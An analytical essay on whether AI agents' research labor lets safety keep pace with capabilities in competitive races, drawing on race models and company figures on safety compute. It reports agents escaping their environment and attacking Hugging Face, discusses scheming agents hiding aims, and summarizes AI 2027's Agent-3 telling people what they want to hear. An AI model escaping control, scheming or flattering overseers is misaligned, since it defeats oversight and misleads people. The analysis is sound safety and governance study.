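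Even if safety research does get the larger boost, companies may respond by going faster, as drivers might with better brakes. In Gan's model, making safety research 25 percent more productive would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 63 percent if the companies kept their pace. But they raise the share of compute they give to capabilities from 50 to 61 percent, so the chance falls only to 66 percent. In a model of two firms, Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find that even if safety advances almost as fast as the firms could possibly develop AI, there is still an equilibrium in which both race at full speed. Neither firm gains by slowing down alone. The firms can slow down in other equilibria, but faster safety research doesn't guarantee that they will.

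### The developer's own need for obedient systems

Companies have commercial reasons to do some alignment research. A company can't sell an agent that ignores its customers' instructions, and it can't safely automate its own research with one that pursues goals other than the company's. Carlsmith expects companies to work on evaluation for the same reasons.

Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development after its agents escaped their intended environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed responsibly for much longer. Better alignment can be the quickest way for a company in this position to resume work, so race pressure itself gives it a reason to invest in alignment.

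This incentive is strongest for failures that a company notices and has to pay for. If an agent deletes a customer's files, the company gets a complaint and perhaps a lawsuit. A scheming agent that behaves well for now does good work and brings in revenue, and looking for its hidden aims costs money. If it later causes a catastrophe, most of the loss falls on other people. A self-interested company may therefore fund a great deal of alignment research and still leave out the part that matters most for preventing a takeover. A company would be an exception if it learned to treat visible failures as warnings of hidden ones, as OpenAI may have done when it paused.

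### When safety research also improves the product

Much research contributes to both safety and capabilities, though the argument so far has treated them as separate uses of labor. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, makes a model more likely to do what its user wants, which makes it both easier to control and easier to sell. The forum post on automation acknowledges that no research area fits neatly into one category. It also warns that tools for automating safety research could speed up capabilities, though it predicts that they will help safety much more.

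This overlap weakens Dickens's argument in one respect, because a company gives up less when it assigns agents to safety work that also improves its product. The overlap also brings dangerous systems closer, but this effect can be fairly small. In the earlier case, safety requires a quarter as much work as capabilities, so a company has to give it 20 percent of its labor. If an hour of safety work also advances capabilities half as much as an hour of capabilities research, the required share rises to about 22 percent. If it advances capabilities just as much, the required share is 25 percent. A company that raised its safety share from 5 to 25 percent because the work was profitable would still be much safer than before.

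The greater difficulty is that a company will prefer safety work that helps sell its products. It has a commercial reason to train models to follow instructions, but less reason to test whether a model that already follows them is hiding something. The overlap between safety and product research also makes it hard to hold a company to a promised share of AI labor for safety, since it could meet its target by reclassifying product research as safety research, without reassigning any agents.

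Gan's study of compute suggests how much this uncertainty matters. He compared 13 sets of assumptions about how safety research works, and asked how well a regulator would do by fixing the division of compute before knowing which set was true. In the ten cases where safety work didn't advance capabilities, the chance of catastrophe under the fixed rule was within 0.28 percentage points of the lowest that a fully informed regulator could reach with the same kind of rule. When safety work did advance capabilities, the gap was as large as 5.9 points in his main case. An informed regulator would have required more safety work there, because that work caused less delay. To know this, the regulator would have to learn from the companies what their safety researchers do.

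## How have AI developers divided labor between safety and capabilities?

AI developers appear to give safety a small share of their research resources, though at least one probably raised that share in 2026. Few figures are public, and most come from the companies themselves. They cover three resources that a company can allocate separately: human staff, computing power and the labor of AI agents. A company could double its safety staff, for example, while its agents spend nearly all their time on capabilities.

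### OpenAI's promise of 20 percent

OpenAI made the clearest promise about resources when it announced its Superalignment team in July 2023. It said it would dedicate 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then to aligning superintelligent AI over the next four years. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that the team never received close to that amount and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for more GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models. One of them said OpenAI never told the team how it would calculate the 20 percent, which could have meant an equal amount each year, or very little for three years and most of it in the fourth.

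Leike and Sutskever, who led the team, left OpenAI that month. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get compute and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then broke up the team and moved its remaining members into other research groups, less than a year into the four-year plan. Leike now leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic, according to Transformer.

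The promise was also smaller than it sounded, because it covered only the compute OpenAI had secured by mid-2023. Suppose a company starts with 100 units of compute, triples its supply each year, and gives safety 20 units every year. Safety gets 20 percent in the first year, 6.7 percent in the second, 2.2 percent in the third, and 0.7 percent in the fourth, when the systems that need aligning are most capable. Over the four years it gets 80 of 4,000 units, or 2 percent.

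This episode supports the diversion argument, that a developer in a race will use its resources for capabilities even if it intends to put safety first. OpenAI itself chose and announced the amount of compute, yet the team still lost out when it competed with the rest of the company for chips. But the team did only part of OpenAI's safety work, and the account of what it received comes from anonymous sources. OpenAI could have settled the matter by publishing how much compute the team used.

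### Safety staff

Figures for safety staff usually show growth or decline without showing what share of the company works on safety. In August 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI earlier that year, told Fortune that by his count only about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on AGI safety there remained. The same month, Google DeepMind's AGI safety and alignment team said it had grown by 39 percent in 2023 and by another 37 percent so far in 2024. Its share of the company could still have fallen if the rest of the company grew faster.

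OpenAI's most recent figure is also a growth rate. In the November 2026 edition of *Research acceleration* (2026), a report on how AI agents are changing its research, the company says that documented workweeks on safety and alignment rose by 77 percent from January to September. It had hired new people and moved existing researchers into the area. No other major research area at OpenAI gained as many workweeks.

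Safety's share of human research effort probably rose, since no other area gained as much as safety did. Suppose safety had 5 percent of the effort in January. For its share to stay at 5 percent, research as a whole would also have had to grow by 77 percent, with safety accounting for only a twentieth of the growth. The rest would have to be spread over at least 19 other areas, which is more than OpenAI is likely to count as major. If research as a whole grew by 20 percent instead, safety's share would have risen to about 7.4 percent.

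This is evidence against the strongest form of the diversion argument, because OpenAI moved people toward safety in the middle of a race. The growth sped up after July, when the company was responding to its agents' attack on Hugging Face, so it also fits the expectation that companies invest most readily in preventing failures that have already embarrassed them. OpenAI's figures don't show how much of the new effort went to preventing similar break-ins and how much went to problems that have not yet caused an incident, such as scheming.

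In August 2026, Anthropic also reassigned roughly 150 engineers to security, reliability and privacy. This was a large response, but it was not alignment research. Better security can stop an agent from leaving its environment or an outsider from stealing a model, and better reliability keeps services running, but neither helps researchers identify or change a model's aims. The move would still give alignment researchers more time if the engineers had been working on capabilities, because it would delay the next system, but it might not if they had been working on other products.

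### Compute

Anthropic has published the most direct figures on how a developer divides its compute. Its September 2026 post, *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, covers how much of its research AI systems perform, how well people and monitors oversee those systems, and where its compute goes. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that safety received about 6 percent of the compute Anthropic used for AI research and development (R&D) in the week of July 13 to 20, and about 12 percent of the compute used for R&D driven by AI systems.

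The 12 percent figure is the closest public measure of the share of AI labor devoted to safety. It measures the compute used rather than the work done, but it separates AI-driven research from the company's other research. Safety's larger share of this compute is consistent with the claim that safety research depends more on labor and less on large training runs. It also suggests that Anthropic was not using its AI systems only for capabilities.

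If AI speeds up safety and capabilities work equally, and this share of compute reflects the share of labor, 12 percent is enough as long as the safety work is no more than about a seventh as large as the capabilities work (12/88). At 6 percent, the limit is about a sixteenth (6/94). Nobody knows how large the safety work actually is relative to the capabilities work.

Anthropic's 6 percent is also below the roughly 9 percent of research compute that safety gets at the start of Gan's model.

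Anthropic considers both of its figures conservative, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. It also cautions that compute is an imperfect measure of effort, because some safety research takes a lot of human time and little computing. The sample covers only one week, so a large training run could lower safety's share without any change in the company's priorities. The sample also predates the August reassignment, so it can't show whether Anthropic's response to that summer's incidents changed the division.

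The share of compute that a company gives to safety also depends on what it counts as safety. OpenAI's monitoring can use about 20 percent as much compute as the AI work it checks, according to *OpenAI заявила, що її AI-агенти вже виконують у 3,1 раза більше роботи*, a Ukrainian news article. Suppose a company's agents use 100 units of compute, 5 of them for safety research, and monitoring the agents takes another 20. Safety's share of the 120 units is about 4 percent if the company counts only the research, and about 21 percent if it also counts the monitoring. Monitoring makes the agents safer to use, but it doesn't produce methods for aligning their successors.

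OpenAI has published no similar division of its compute, but it has reported how its GPU use changed after it restricted its most capable model. The September edition of its *Research acceleration* (2026) describes new security rules that OpenAI imposed on August 7, after early evidence that its Astra model might have critical cyberattack capabilities. In the following week, the number of GPUs assigned to Astra-class models in the reinforcement learning work OpenAI analyzed fell by 59.2 percent. The number assigned to other models rose by 17.2 percent, which made up for about 85 percent of the drop. These figures imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the GPUs, and that the total fell by about 2 percent.

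OpenAI concluded that compute "remains valuable and flexible" and that researchers will find other uses for it when new controls block the first one. The company did not separate safety from capabilities in these figures, so some of the replacement work may have been safety research. But restricting one model did not automatically free a large amount of compute for safety. Somebody has to assign it to safety work, as OpenAI had done shortly before. From July 20 to August 6, most of the GPU time in its Astra-class reinforcement learning experiments went to runs intended to test safety and security improvements, though the total was much reduced because the company had paused other training after the Hugging Face attack.

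### Measures of AI labor

AI companies now publish several measures of how much research their agents do, but most of them leave out what the research is for.

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index rates research tasks by how much of the work its Claude models perform, on a scale developed by Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the levels most relevant to the current figures. At level 3, AI "collaborates" and can do large parts of a task under close human direction. At level 4, AI "leads" and can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At level 5, AI would find a problem, solve it, test the solution and put it into use without a person.

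凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Anthropic built the index by collecting about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July 2026, including Slack messages. It organized them into a hierarchy with 378 categories at the most detailed level. Claude then investigated how people and AI systems carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels. By August, Claude led 26 percent of the work, up from less than 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent of the work was at level 3 or above, and none at level 5.

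The sharp rise partly reflects the threshold between two levels. If many tasks move from just below level 4 to just above it, the share that Claude "leads" can grow quickly even if each task changes only a little. Claude may also have judged its own work too generously. A larger problem for the diversion argument is that the 26 percent figure covers all R&D. It could be the same whether Claude led half of the capabilities work and hardly any safety work, or the reverse.

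OpenAI defines an agent-workday as eight hours of agent running time, counting the time of every agent that runs in parallel. By mid-August 2026, its research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. This amounts to 24.8 hours of agent time per eight-hour human day, as eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out. The figure doesn't measure how much the agents achieved.

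By October the figure had reached 5.7 agent-workdays, 11 times as many as in May. But Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) gives this number per researcher per calendar day, so it isn't directly comparable with the August figure. If researchers work five days a week, it equals about eight agent-workdays per human workday, so the increase since August was probably larger than the published numbers suggest.

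On many tasks, a day of agent time is worth less than a day of a researcher's time. In October, OpenAI's agents completed an estimated 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35 percent of those that would take four to eight. Researchers still value the agents highly. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news article, describes a survey in which OpenAI asked 101 members of its research division what they would give up to keep advanced coding agents for three months. The median answers, to separate questions, were 40 percent of their team's staff and 30 percent of its compute.

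If these answers are even roughly right, a count of human safety staff leaves out much of the labor available to a company. But surveys like this one are unreliable. In a May review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) concluded that the company's staff survey offered little evidence about the level of risk. Its reasons included the small sample, the wording of the questions, and earlier research showing people answer such questions inaccurately.

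OpenAI also sorts the text its agents produce by stage of research, such as designing an experiment, writing code, running it and analyzing the results. All of these categories grew from January to August, although agents still did very little high-level planning. The categories don't separate safety from capabilities because both kinds of research go through the same stages. An agent that watches a training run could be helping to make a model more honest or better at programming.

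METR's investigation of Anthropic measured the results of the labor and found that benchmark scores had been growing 1.9 times as fast as before. METR was less precise in its overall judgment, saying it would not be surprised if the true acceleration on well-specified tasks were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The researchers examined internal data over about 11 weeks, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, and did not all agree on the estimates. METR takes no payment for its work, though AI companies give it access to their models.

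This is the most independent evidence about AI research labor at any developer, but it concerns only capabilities. METR did not estimate how much faster Anthropic's alignment research had become. It probably could have examined how the company divides its labor, but it was trying to answer a different question. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's list of the data it could see, which included staff numbers, training compute in many areas, and spending on AI agents over time.

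One small piece of evidence suggests that agents' ideas are reaching capabilities research first. OpenAI asked researchers where the main ideas behind two recent models had come from. The pre-training researchers credited people with all the main ideas for the first model, GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some described developing ideas together with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one credited it with key insights. The researchers who worked on safety monitoring credited people with every idea they named for both models. So did those who worked on post-training, the later stage that shapes a model's behavior. Because post-training is partly capabilities research, the pattern may have more to do with pre-training than with capabilities in general. The evidence also comes from the recollections of only a few people.

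### What would settle the question

The record supports part of the diversion argument. OpenAI didn't meet its largest public commitment to safety compute, and Anthropic, which presents safety as central to its purpose, used about 6 percent of its research compute for safety in the one week it has described. Companies have also moved resources most visibly after incidents that harmed others or embarrassed the companies themselves. But the record doesn't show that developers give nearly all new AI labor to capabilities. Anthropic's 12 percent is some evidence that they don't, and OpenAI has probably increased safety's share of its human effort.

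A small share can still be a lot of labor. In August, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents working on research and engineering at any one time on its most-used internal platform alone. If 12 percent of them did safety work, that would be 3,600 agents, about six times the roughly 600 people who worked full-time on catastrophic AI risks worldwide in 2025. This comparison is rough, because an agent is not equivalent to a researcher and the 12 percent is a share of compute from July.

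The diversion argument depends most on how a company divides additional AI labor between safety and capabilities. Suppose a tenth of OpenAI's AI labor went to safety when each researcher used 0.5 agent-workdays a day, and a twentieth when each used 5.7. Safety labor would have grown nearly sixfold, from 0.05 to about 0.29 agent-workdays a day per researcher, but only about 4.5 percent of the added labor would have gone to safety. Outsiders need to know both the amount of safety labor and its share of the total, for at least two dates, because the growth alone would make the company seem to be doing well and the share alone would make it seem to be cutting back.

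*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan et al., March 2026) proposes that companies and independent organizations track a broader set of measures, with government support. These measures include the share of R&D spending that goes to capital rather than people, how researchers spend their time, and incidents in which AI systems subvert their developers' controls. One reason the paper gives for collecting this data is to learn whether automation speeds up capabilities more than safety.

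Measures of spending and time could show how much automated labor a company has and what its people still do. To test the diversion argument, a company would also have to record the purpose of the work. At a minimum, it would need to publish:

- the amount and share of agent labor that goes to alignment research, at regular intervals, with the same figures for human researchers and compute;
- a definition of alignment research that it does not change from one report to the next, with monitoring, security and ordinary product improvements listed separately;
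- how it classifies work that serves both safety and capabilities, with enough examples for an outsider to check the classification.

Even complete figures on labor wouldn't show whether safety research was keeping up with capabilities research, because an hour of AI labor may achieve less in one than in the other. A company would also need to estimate how much AI had sped up each, and nobody has yet published such an estimate for alignment.

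Some of this information is commercially sensitive. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the company's heavy redactions to METR's report, arguing that details of what was speeding up its research could help rivals go faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) includes his full statement. His argument is reasonable for hiding a training technique but much weaker for hiding the percentage of agent labor that goes to alignment, because rivals would learn little from that figure about how to build a better model.

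Outside checks are feasible too. Anthropic plans to have independent evaluators from several organizations work inside the company, with access comparable to its own risk assessment teams', and monitor measures like those in its September post. If the evaluators can inspect the records behind the 6 and 12 percent figures, they could check what Anthropic counts as safety research and whether the share of safety research rises or falls as the agents do more of the work.

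## Can cheap AI labor lower the alignment tax enough for a race?

Even if AI agents find good safety methods, a company in a race may decide not to use them if the alignment tax is too large. Cheap AI labor lowers some parts of this tax far more than others, and competing companies may use the savings to go faster.

### The parts of the tax

A company first pays for research to develop and test an alignment method. It may then have to delay a release to finish the safety work. Finally, the safer system may have a lasting loss of performance or speed, for example if it refuses some legitimate requests or needs a second model to check its work.

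Cheap AI labor directly lowers the research cost. Claude Sonnet 5, for instance, tested more than 50 ways to align an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 in about 60 hours. It reduces delay less, because agents can write code and analyze results quickly but can't shorten a long training run or a difficult human decision. It doesn't reduce a lasting loss, such as a safety check that makes every answer 10 percent slower, unless the research finds a better method.

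In this invented example, the speed of AI labor reduces the alignment tax far more than its low price does. A safety method costs $50 million to develop and delays a product by two months. The product would earn $500 million a month, but the method reduces that income by 3 percent for the first two years. The delay costs $1 billion and the lasting loss $360 million, so the whole tax is $1.41 billion. If AI makes the research ten times cheaper and changes nothing else, the tax falls by only about 3 percent. If AI also halves the delay, the tax falls to $865 million. A better method with no lasting loss would bring it down to $505 million.

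Delay isn't always a loss, however. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) show that the advantage of being first can push companies to release a risky system too early, especially if their technologies are similar. But companies may also hold back to learn from a rival's experience. A company that is already waiting for this reason loses little by doing safety work in the meantime.

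### A 13-week lead

Suppose a leading company is 13 weeks ahead of its nearest rival and its new system needs 26 weeks of safety work. If the company stops capabilities research to do this work, the rival catches up when the work is half finished.

AI agents can do 16 of those 26 weeks of work ten times as fast. The other 10 weeks consist of training runs and human judgment, which agents can't speed up. The safety work now takes

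16 / 10 + 10 = 11.6 weeks,

so the company finishes with more than a week to spare.

But the rival probably has AI agents too. If those agents double the rival's pace, it catches up in 6.5 weeks. The leader then can't finish in time, however much AI labor it has, because the 10 fixed weeks alone are longer than its lead.

The 13-week lead already accounts for the AI help the rival has now, so it shrinks only if the rival gets faster. Even with a tenfold speedup of its own, the leader can tolerate a rival speedup of at most 12 percent. The table shows the speedup the leader would need on the 16 weeks of work that agents can do.

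| Rival's pace | Weeks until it catches up | Speedup the leader needs |
|---|---:|---:|
| Unchanged | 13.0 | 5.3 times |
| 10% faster | 11.8 | 8.8 times |
| 20% faster | 10.8 | 19.2 times |
| 30% faster | 10.0 | Impossible |
| Twice as fast | 6.5 | Impossible |

To stay ahead of a rival that has doubled its pace, the leader would have to cut the 10 fixed weeks to 4.9, or do part of the work before it stops capabilities research. If 5.1 of the 11.6 weeks ran alongside that research, the other 6.5 would fit within the lead. Only safety work that doesn't require the finished system can be done early.

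The example treats the moment when the rival catches up as the leader's deadline. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of technology races between states by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, gives some support for this. If the competitors are only moderately hostile, or the trailing state isn't very capable, the trailing state doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader.

### What current methods cost

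Safety training can cause lasting losses in performance. In Anthropic's experiment on ten alignment failures, the agents' best methods all made small models worse at following instructions, in some cases by enough that customers would probably notice. But the agents had little reason to avoid this, because a smaller loss earned no extra credit once a method had avoided disqualification. If researchers scored agents on performance as well as safety, the agents might find methods with a lower alignment tax.

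Anthropic took a step in this direction in the Sonnet 5 run, which limited refusals of harmless requests and still achieved a large improvement on the safety audit. Agents can therefore work within a limit on at least one kind of lasting loss.

Monitoring uses computing power for as long as a system runs. OpenAI's monitoring can use about 20 percent as much compute as the AI work it checks. If a company takes this compute from its research, the research loses one-sixth of its compute, because 20 of every 120 units go to monitoring.

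The takeoff model by Gan can turn this into a rough delay. The model assumes that quadrupling research compute doubles the pace of progress, and that a company's total compute keeps growing while it works. A company that slows down therefore reaches each later stage with more compute than it would otherwise have had, and makes up some of the lost time. If a takeoff would last 18 months at full speed, and the company keeps a fraction q of its research compute, the new length T in months satisfies

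2^(T/12) = 1 + (2^1.5 − 1) / √q.

With q = 5/6, T is about 19 months. Monitoring would delay the company by one month, so a leader with a three-month lead would still be ahead. Even losing half its research compute would delay it by only about four months. These figures depend on Gan's assumptions about compute, which he did not estimate from company data.

Cheaper AI wouldn't reduce the 20 percent, because the work and the monitoring would become cheaper together. To lower it, researchers would have to invent a better monitor, such as a small model that catches as much as a large one.

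The alignment tax can also be negative, when safety work improves the product, as reinforcement learning from human feedback does. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) gives the example of driverless cars, which few people would buy if they weren't safe. At the other extreme, a company may have to accept a weaker system to get a safe one, as in one ending of the AI 2027 scenario.

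Measurements of the alignment tax come from today's models, and the tax may be much higher once AI is moderately superhuman. The measurements still suggest that a developer with a lead of a few months could use some current methods without falling behind.

### How much safety a team chooses in a race

A company that can afford a safety method may still choose not to use it, because its best choice depends on what its rivals do. Researchers study such choices by looking for a Nash equilibrium, in which no competitor can do better by changing only its own decision.

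*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of this kind for AI, in which n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team receives a random capability c between 0 and μ, then chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

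Success is worth 1 to the winning team and 1 − e to each losing team, where e is the enmity between the teams. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone. When e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

A team that lowers its safety is more likely to win but less likely to survive its own victory. Its best choice depends on what it knows:

- If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, every team chooses a safety level of μ / (e × n).
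- If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses c / (e × n − e + 1), so weaker teams take greater risks.
- If everyone knows everything, the most capable team wins and chooses Δ / e, where Δ is its lead over the second team.

In each case, a result above 1 means complete safety. With full information and e at 1, the leader uses its whole lead for safety, so a team with a tiny lead can add very little safety without falling behind. The company with a 13-week lead faces the same tradeoff.

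When μ is 2, capabilities vary over a range twice as wide as that of safety levels, and the formulas give the following chances of disaster.

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Armstrong and colleagues found that more enmity between teams always raises the risk. Adding teams also raises it, with one exception. If each team knows only its own capability, and capability matters much more than risk-taking, adding teams can lower the risk. In that case only weak teams take chances, and a weak team is less likely to win when it has more rivals.

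In Gan's model, danger also rises with the number of competitors. Two companies in a race put 11 percent of their compute into capabilities research, three put in 50 percent, and four or five put in 95 percent, the most the model allows. The chance of catastrophe rises from 53 to 75 to 81 percent. This version assumes that adding companies doesn't by itself make the industry more dangerous. When Gan instead assumed that each added company brings its own danger, companies could respond to more competition by slowing down, but the total risk still rose in the cases he calculated, which ranged from one company to five.

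Although Armstrong and colleagues didn't discuss AI labor, their model implies that risk falls when teams have to give up less performance for safety. In the model, a team loses one unit of its score for each unit of safety. Halving that loss is mathematically the same as doubling μ, and a larger μ lowers the risk regardless of what the teams know. For two fully informed teams with an enmity of 1, raising μ from 1 to 2 lowers the chance of disaster from 67 to 42 percent. If the teams know nothing about capabilities, each one gives up as much of its score as before and gets twice as much safety. A team starts using the improvement to go faster only after it reaches complete safety.

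### Whether rivals should know how far ahead they are

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that a race is more dangerous when teams know about capabilities. The race is always safest when no team has this knowledge, because teams that learn they are close together cut back on safety to get ahead.

That result depends on the assumption that the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck. Its model has two competing states and a number m, called decisiveness, that determines how much a lead improves a state's chance of winning. A state ahead by 0.1 wins about 52 percent of the time when m is 1 and 99 percent when m is 50.

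Races are usually more dangerous when decisiveness (m) is high, because a small sacrifice of safety can then decide the outcome. Making capabilities public leads states to compete less if they turn out to be far apart, but to cut safety drastically if they turn out to be close. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when decisiveness is high. They cite the Manhattan Project, in which the United States put speed ahead of safety partly because it didn't know how little progress Germany had made toward a bomb.

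In Gan's model, a three-month lead only slightly improves a company's chance of winning the commercial prize. A company that far ahead of two equal rivals has about a 39 percent chance, compared with 33 percent if all three are level. Using the whole lead for safety would lower its chance by only about five percentage points. These figures follow from Gan's assumptions, so they aren't evidence about how much a real lead is worth. But if real markets are similar, companies may overestimate what they would lose by letting a rival catch up.

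Knowing whether a rival has stopped development can affect a race differently from knowing how capable the rival is. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that keep developing a technology until each decides to stop for good. The danger comes from further development, so it ends when both have stopped. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, there is a limit to how far they go, provided the risk of further progress eventually outweighs the profit. If they find out too slowly, both may keep going forever, which makes disaster certain. A company may therefore reduce risk by letting rivals verify that it has stopped for safety work, even if publishing its exact capabilities would intensify the race.

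These models assume that competitors calculate their best choices, which real people may not do. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game in which people chose between safe and unsafe development. Players in a weak position took more risks, as in the model by Armstrong and colleagues. The game simplifies the choices that AI companies face, but the result suggests that cheap AI labor may improve safety least at the companies that are behind.

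### When companies spend the savings on speed

An alignment method that sacrifices little performance may reduce risk less than its inventors expect. *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (Trager, Bova and colleagues, 2022) describes a breakthrough that lets companies align many AI systems this way. Every company learns to use it, but a few years later their systems are just as risky as before.

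Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* explains that a safety method makes a system of a given power less dangerous, but also lets a company build a more powerful system at the old level of danger. A company trying to beat its rivals may choose the extra power. This is risk compensation, the tendency to take more risks when an activity becomes safer. Seatbelts and bicycle helmets usually keep most of their benefit despite this tendency, but competition makes it stronger.

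In the model, cheaper safety fails to reduce risk when companies can still gain performance by accepting more danger. If they are already near the practical limit of performance, it does reduce risk, because they have little more performance to gain. A small drop in the cost of safety may therefore have no effect on risk, while a large one lets companies reach the limit and leaves some of the benefit for safety. Cheaper safety may also help more when companies are careless than when they are moderately careful, because careless companies are probably at the limit already. Modeling Cooperation acknowledges that safety research could also raise the limit, in which case companies would use some of the safety gain to increase performance.

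In this model, a safety improvement can even increase total risk, but only if it works at every level of performance and a particular mathematical formula determines who wins the race. Modeling Cooperation considers this highly unlikely in practice. The more plausible danger is that risk falls by less than it should, or not at all.

In Gan's model, racing companies also go faster when safety research becomes more productive, but the extra speed cancels only 26 to 34 percent of the reduction in risk. They speed up because there is less danger left for an extra month of delay to remove. They also speed up when safety research becomes much less productive, because a month of delay then removes too little danger to justify waiting.

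More safety research has a similar effect. If a rule requires all three companies to raise safety from 5 to 25 percent of their compute, they put the remaining 75 percent into capabilities research and leave none for serving customers. The chance of catastrophe still falls, from 75 percent to about 54 percent. The companies in this model ignore the income they lose from customers, so the model probably exaggerates how much compute real companies would move from customers to capabilities research.

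In all these cases safety becomes cheaper or more productive while capabilities research stays the same. AI labor makes both cheaper. Jensen and colleagues study this situation with a model in which companies buy compute and divide it between performance and safety. They say that the same analysis could apply to another important input, so it can also describe AI labor. Each company's results are

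performance = B × (input for performance)^β

safety = A × (input for safety)^α / performance^θ.

A and B measure how productive the company is, and α and β measure how quickly safety and performance improve with more input. The exponent θ measures how much harder it is to make a system safe as it gets more powerful, so a high θ means a large safety tax. "Safety" here is the odds that the company doesn't cause a disaster. A value of 4 means odds of 4 to 1, or an 80 percent chance of avoiding a disaster.

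If a company uses k times as much of the input for both purposes, its safety changes by a factor of k^(α − θ × β). With identical competitors, a cheaper input makes the world less safe if θ is greater than α / β, and safer if θ is smaller. For example, suppose α and β are both 0.5, and a company that starts with an 80 percent chance of avoiding disaster uses ten times as much labor for each purpose. If θ is 0.5, its chance rises to about 88 percent. If θ is 1.5, its chance falls to about 69 percent, even though it does ten times as much safety work and devotes the same share of its labor to it.

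It isn't clear which case is closer to reality. Jensen and colleagues found far less research on how safety improves with more compute than on how performance does. But in their model, abundant AI labor could fail to help because it would give companies more powerful systems as well as more safety research, and the added research might not be enough to control the added power.

Faster safety research could also make companies more willing to slow down. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two firms face danger only when the more advanced one gets ahead of what current safety knowledge can handle, and they can pause until safety catches up. If the leader is six months of full-speed development ahead of safety, and safety advances half as fast as the firms can, the pause lasts 12 months. If safety advances at 80 percent of their speed, the pause lasts 7.5 months. A shorter pause costs less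 profit, so firms have reason to pause together under a wider range of conditions. But they may still race, and pausing is harder to sustain if a firm can hide its new capabilities for a while. The model also assumes that safety research advances at a fixed rate and costs the firms nothing, while real companies have to pay for it.

If only one company has cheaper labor, the effect on safety depends on how much cheaper it is. Jensen and colleagues find that a modest advantage can lower overall safety, because the company uses it to compete harder. If the advantage is large enough, the company's rivals can no longer compete, and it can win while putting most of its effort into safety. This result assumes that the prize for winning is fixed, so the company gains nothing from being more capable once it is sure to win. It also requires the company to keep its cheap labor to itself, which is difficult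 if it sells the same AI agents to its rivals.

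## What do the two endings of AI 2027 show?

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a month-by-month scenario of how a company in a race might use AI systems to align more capable ones. Its two endings depend on a single decision about whether to slow down. In one ending, the company continues at nearly full speed, and AI systems eventually kill almost everyone. In the other, it slows down for a few months, and humanity survives.

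The AI Futures Project published the scenario in April 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen developed most of the story, Romeo Dean worked on the forecasts of computing power and security, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it more engaging. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. Vice President JD Vance has read the scenario, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

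AI 2027's authors chose 2027 as the most likely single year for superhuman AI to arrive. Their median dates were somewhat later, so they thought it would probably arrive after 2027. Their newest forecasts have moved back toward 2027.

### Why Agent-3 fails to align Agent-4

The story is about OpenBrain, a fictional American company three to nine months ahead of its competitors, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. OpenBrain follows the plan that Leike and Sutskever announced for OpenAI in 2023. It aligns a model as well as it can with existing methods, checks the result, and uses that model to find better ways to align the next one.

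By March 2027, OpenBrain is running 200,000 copies of Agent-3, an AI that programs better than any human. OpenBrain's attempt to align it partly succeeds. Agent-3 isn't plotting against the company, but it tries to produce work that looks good to OpenBrain, whether or not it is. It passes honesty tests on well-defined machine learning tasks, because researchers can recognize dishonest answers and train against them, but on philosophical questions it tells people what they want to hear.

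The check is inconclusive. Agent-3 behaves as an aligned model would, but a model waiting for its chance to act against the company might behave the same way. Most of the staff who know about Agent-3 assume it is aligned because they have no specific evidence that it isn't. They then use it to align Agent-4.

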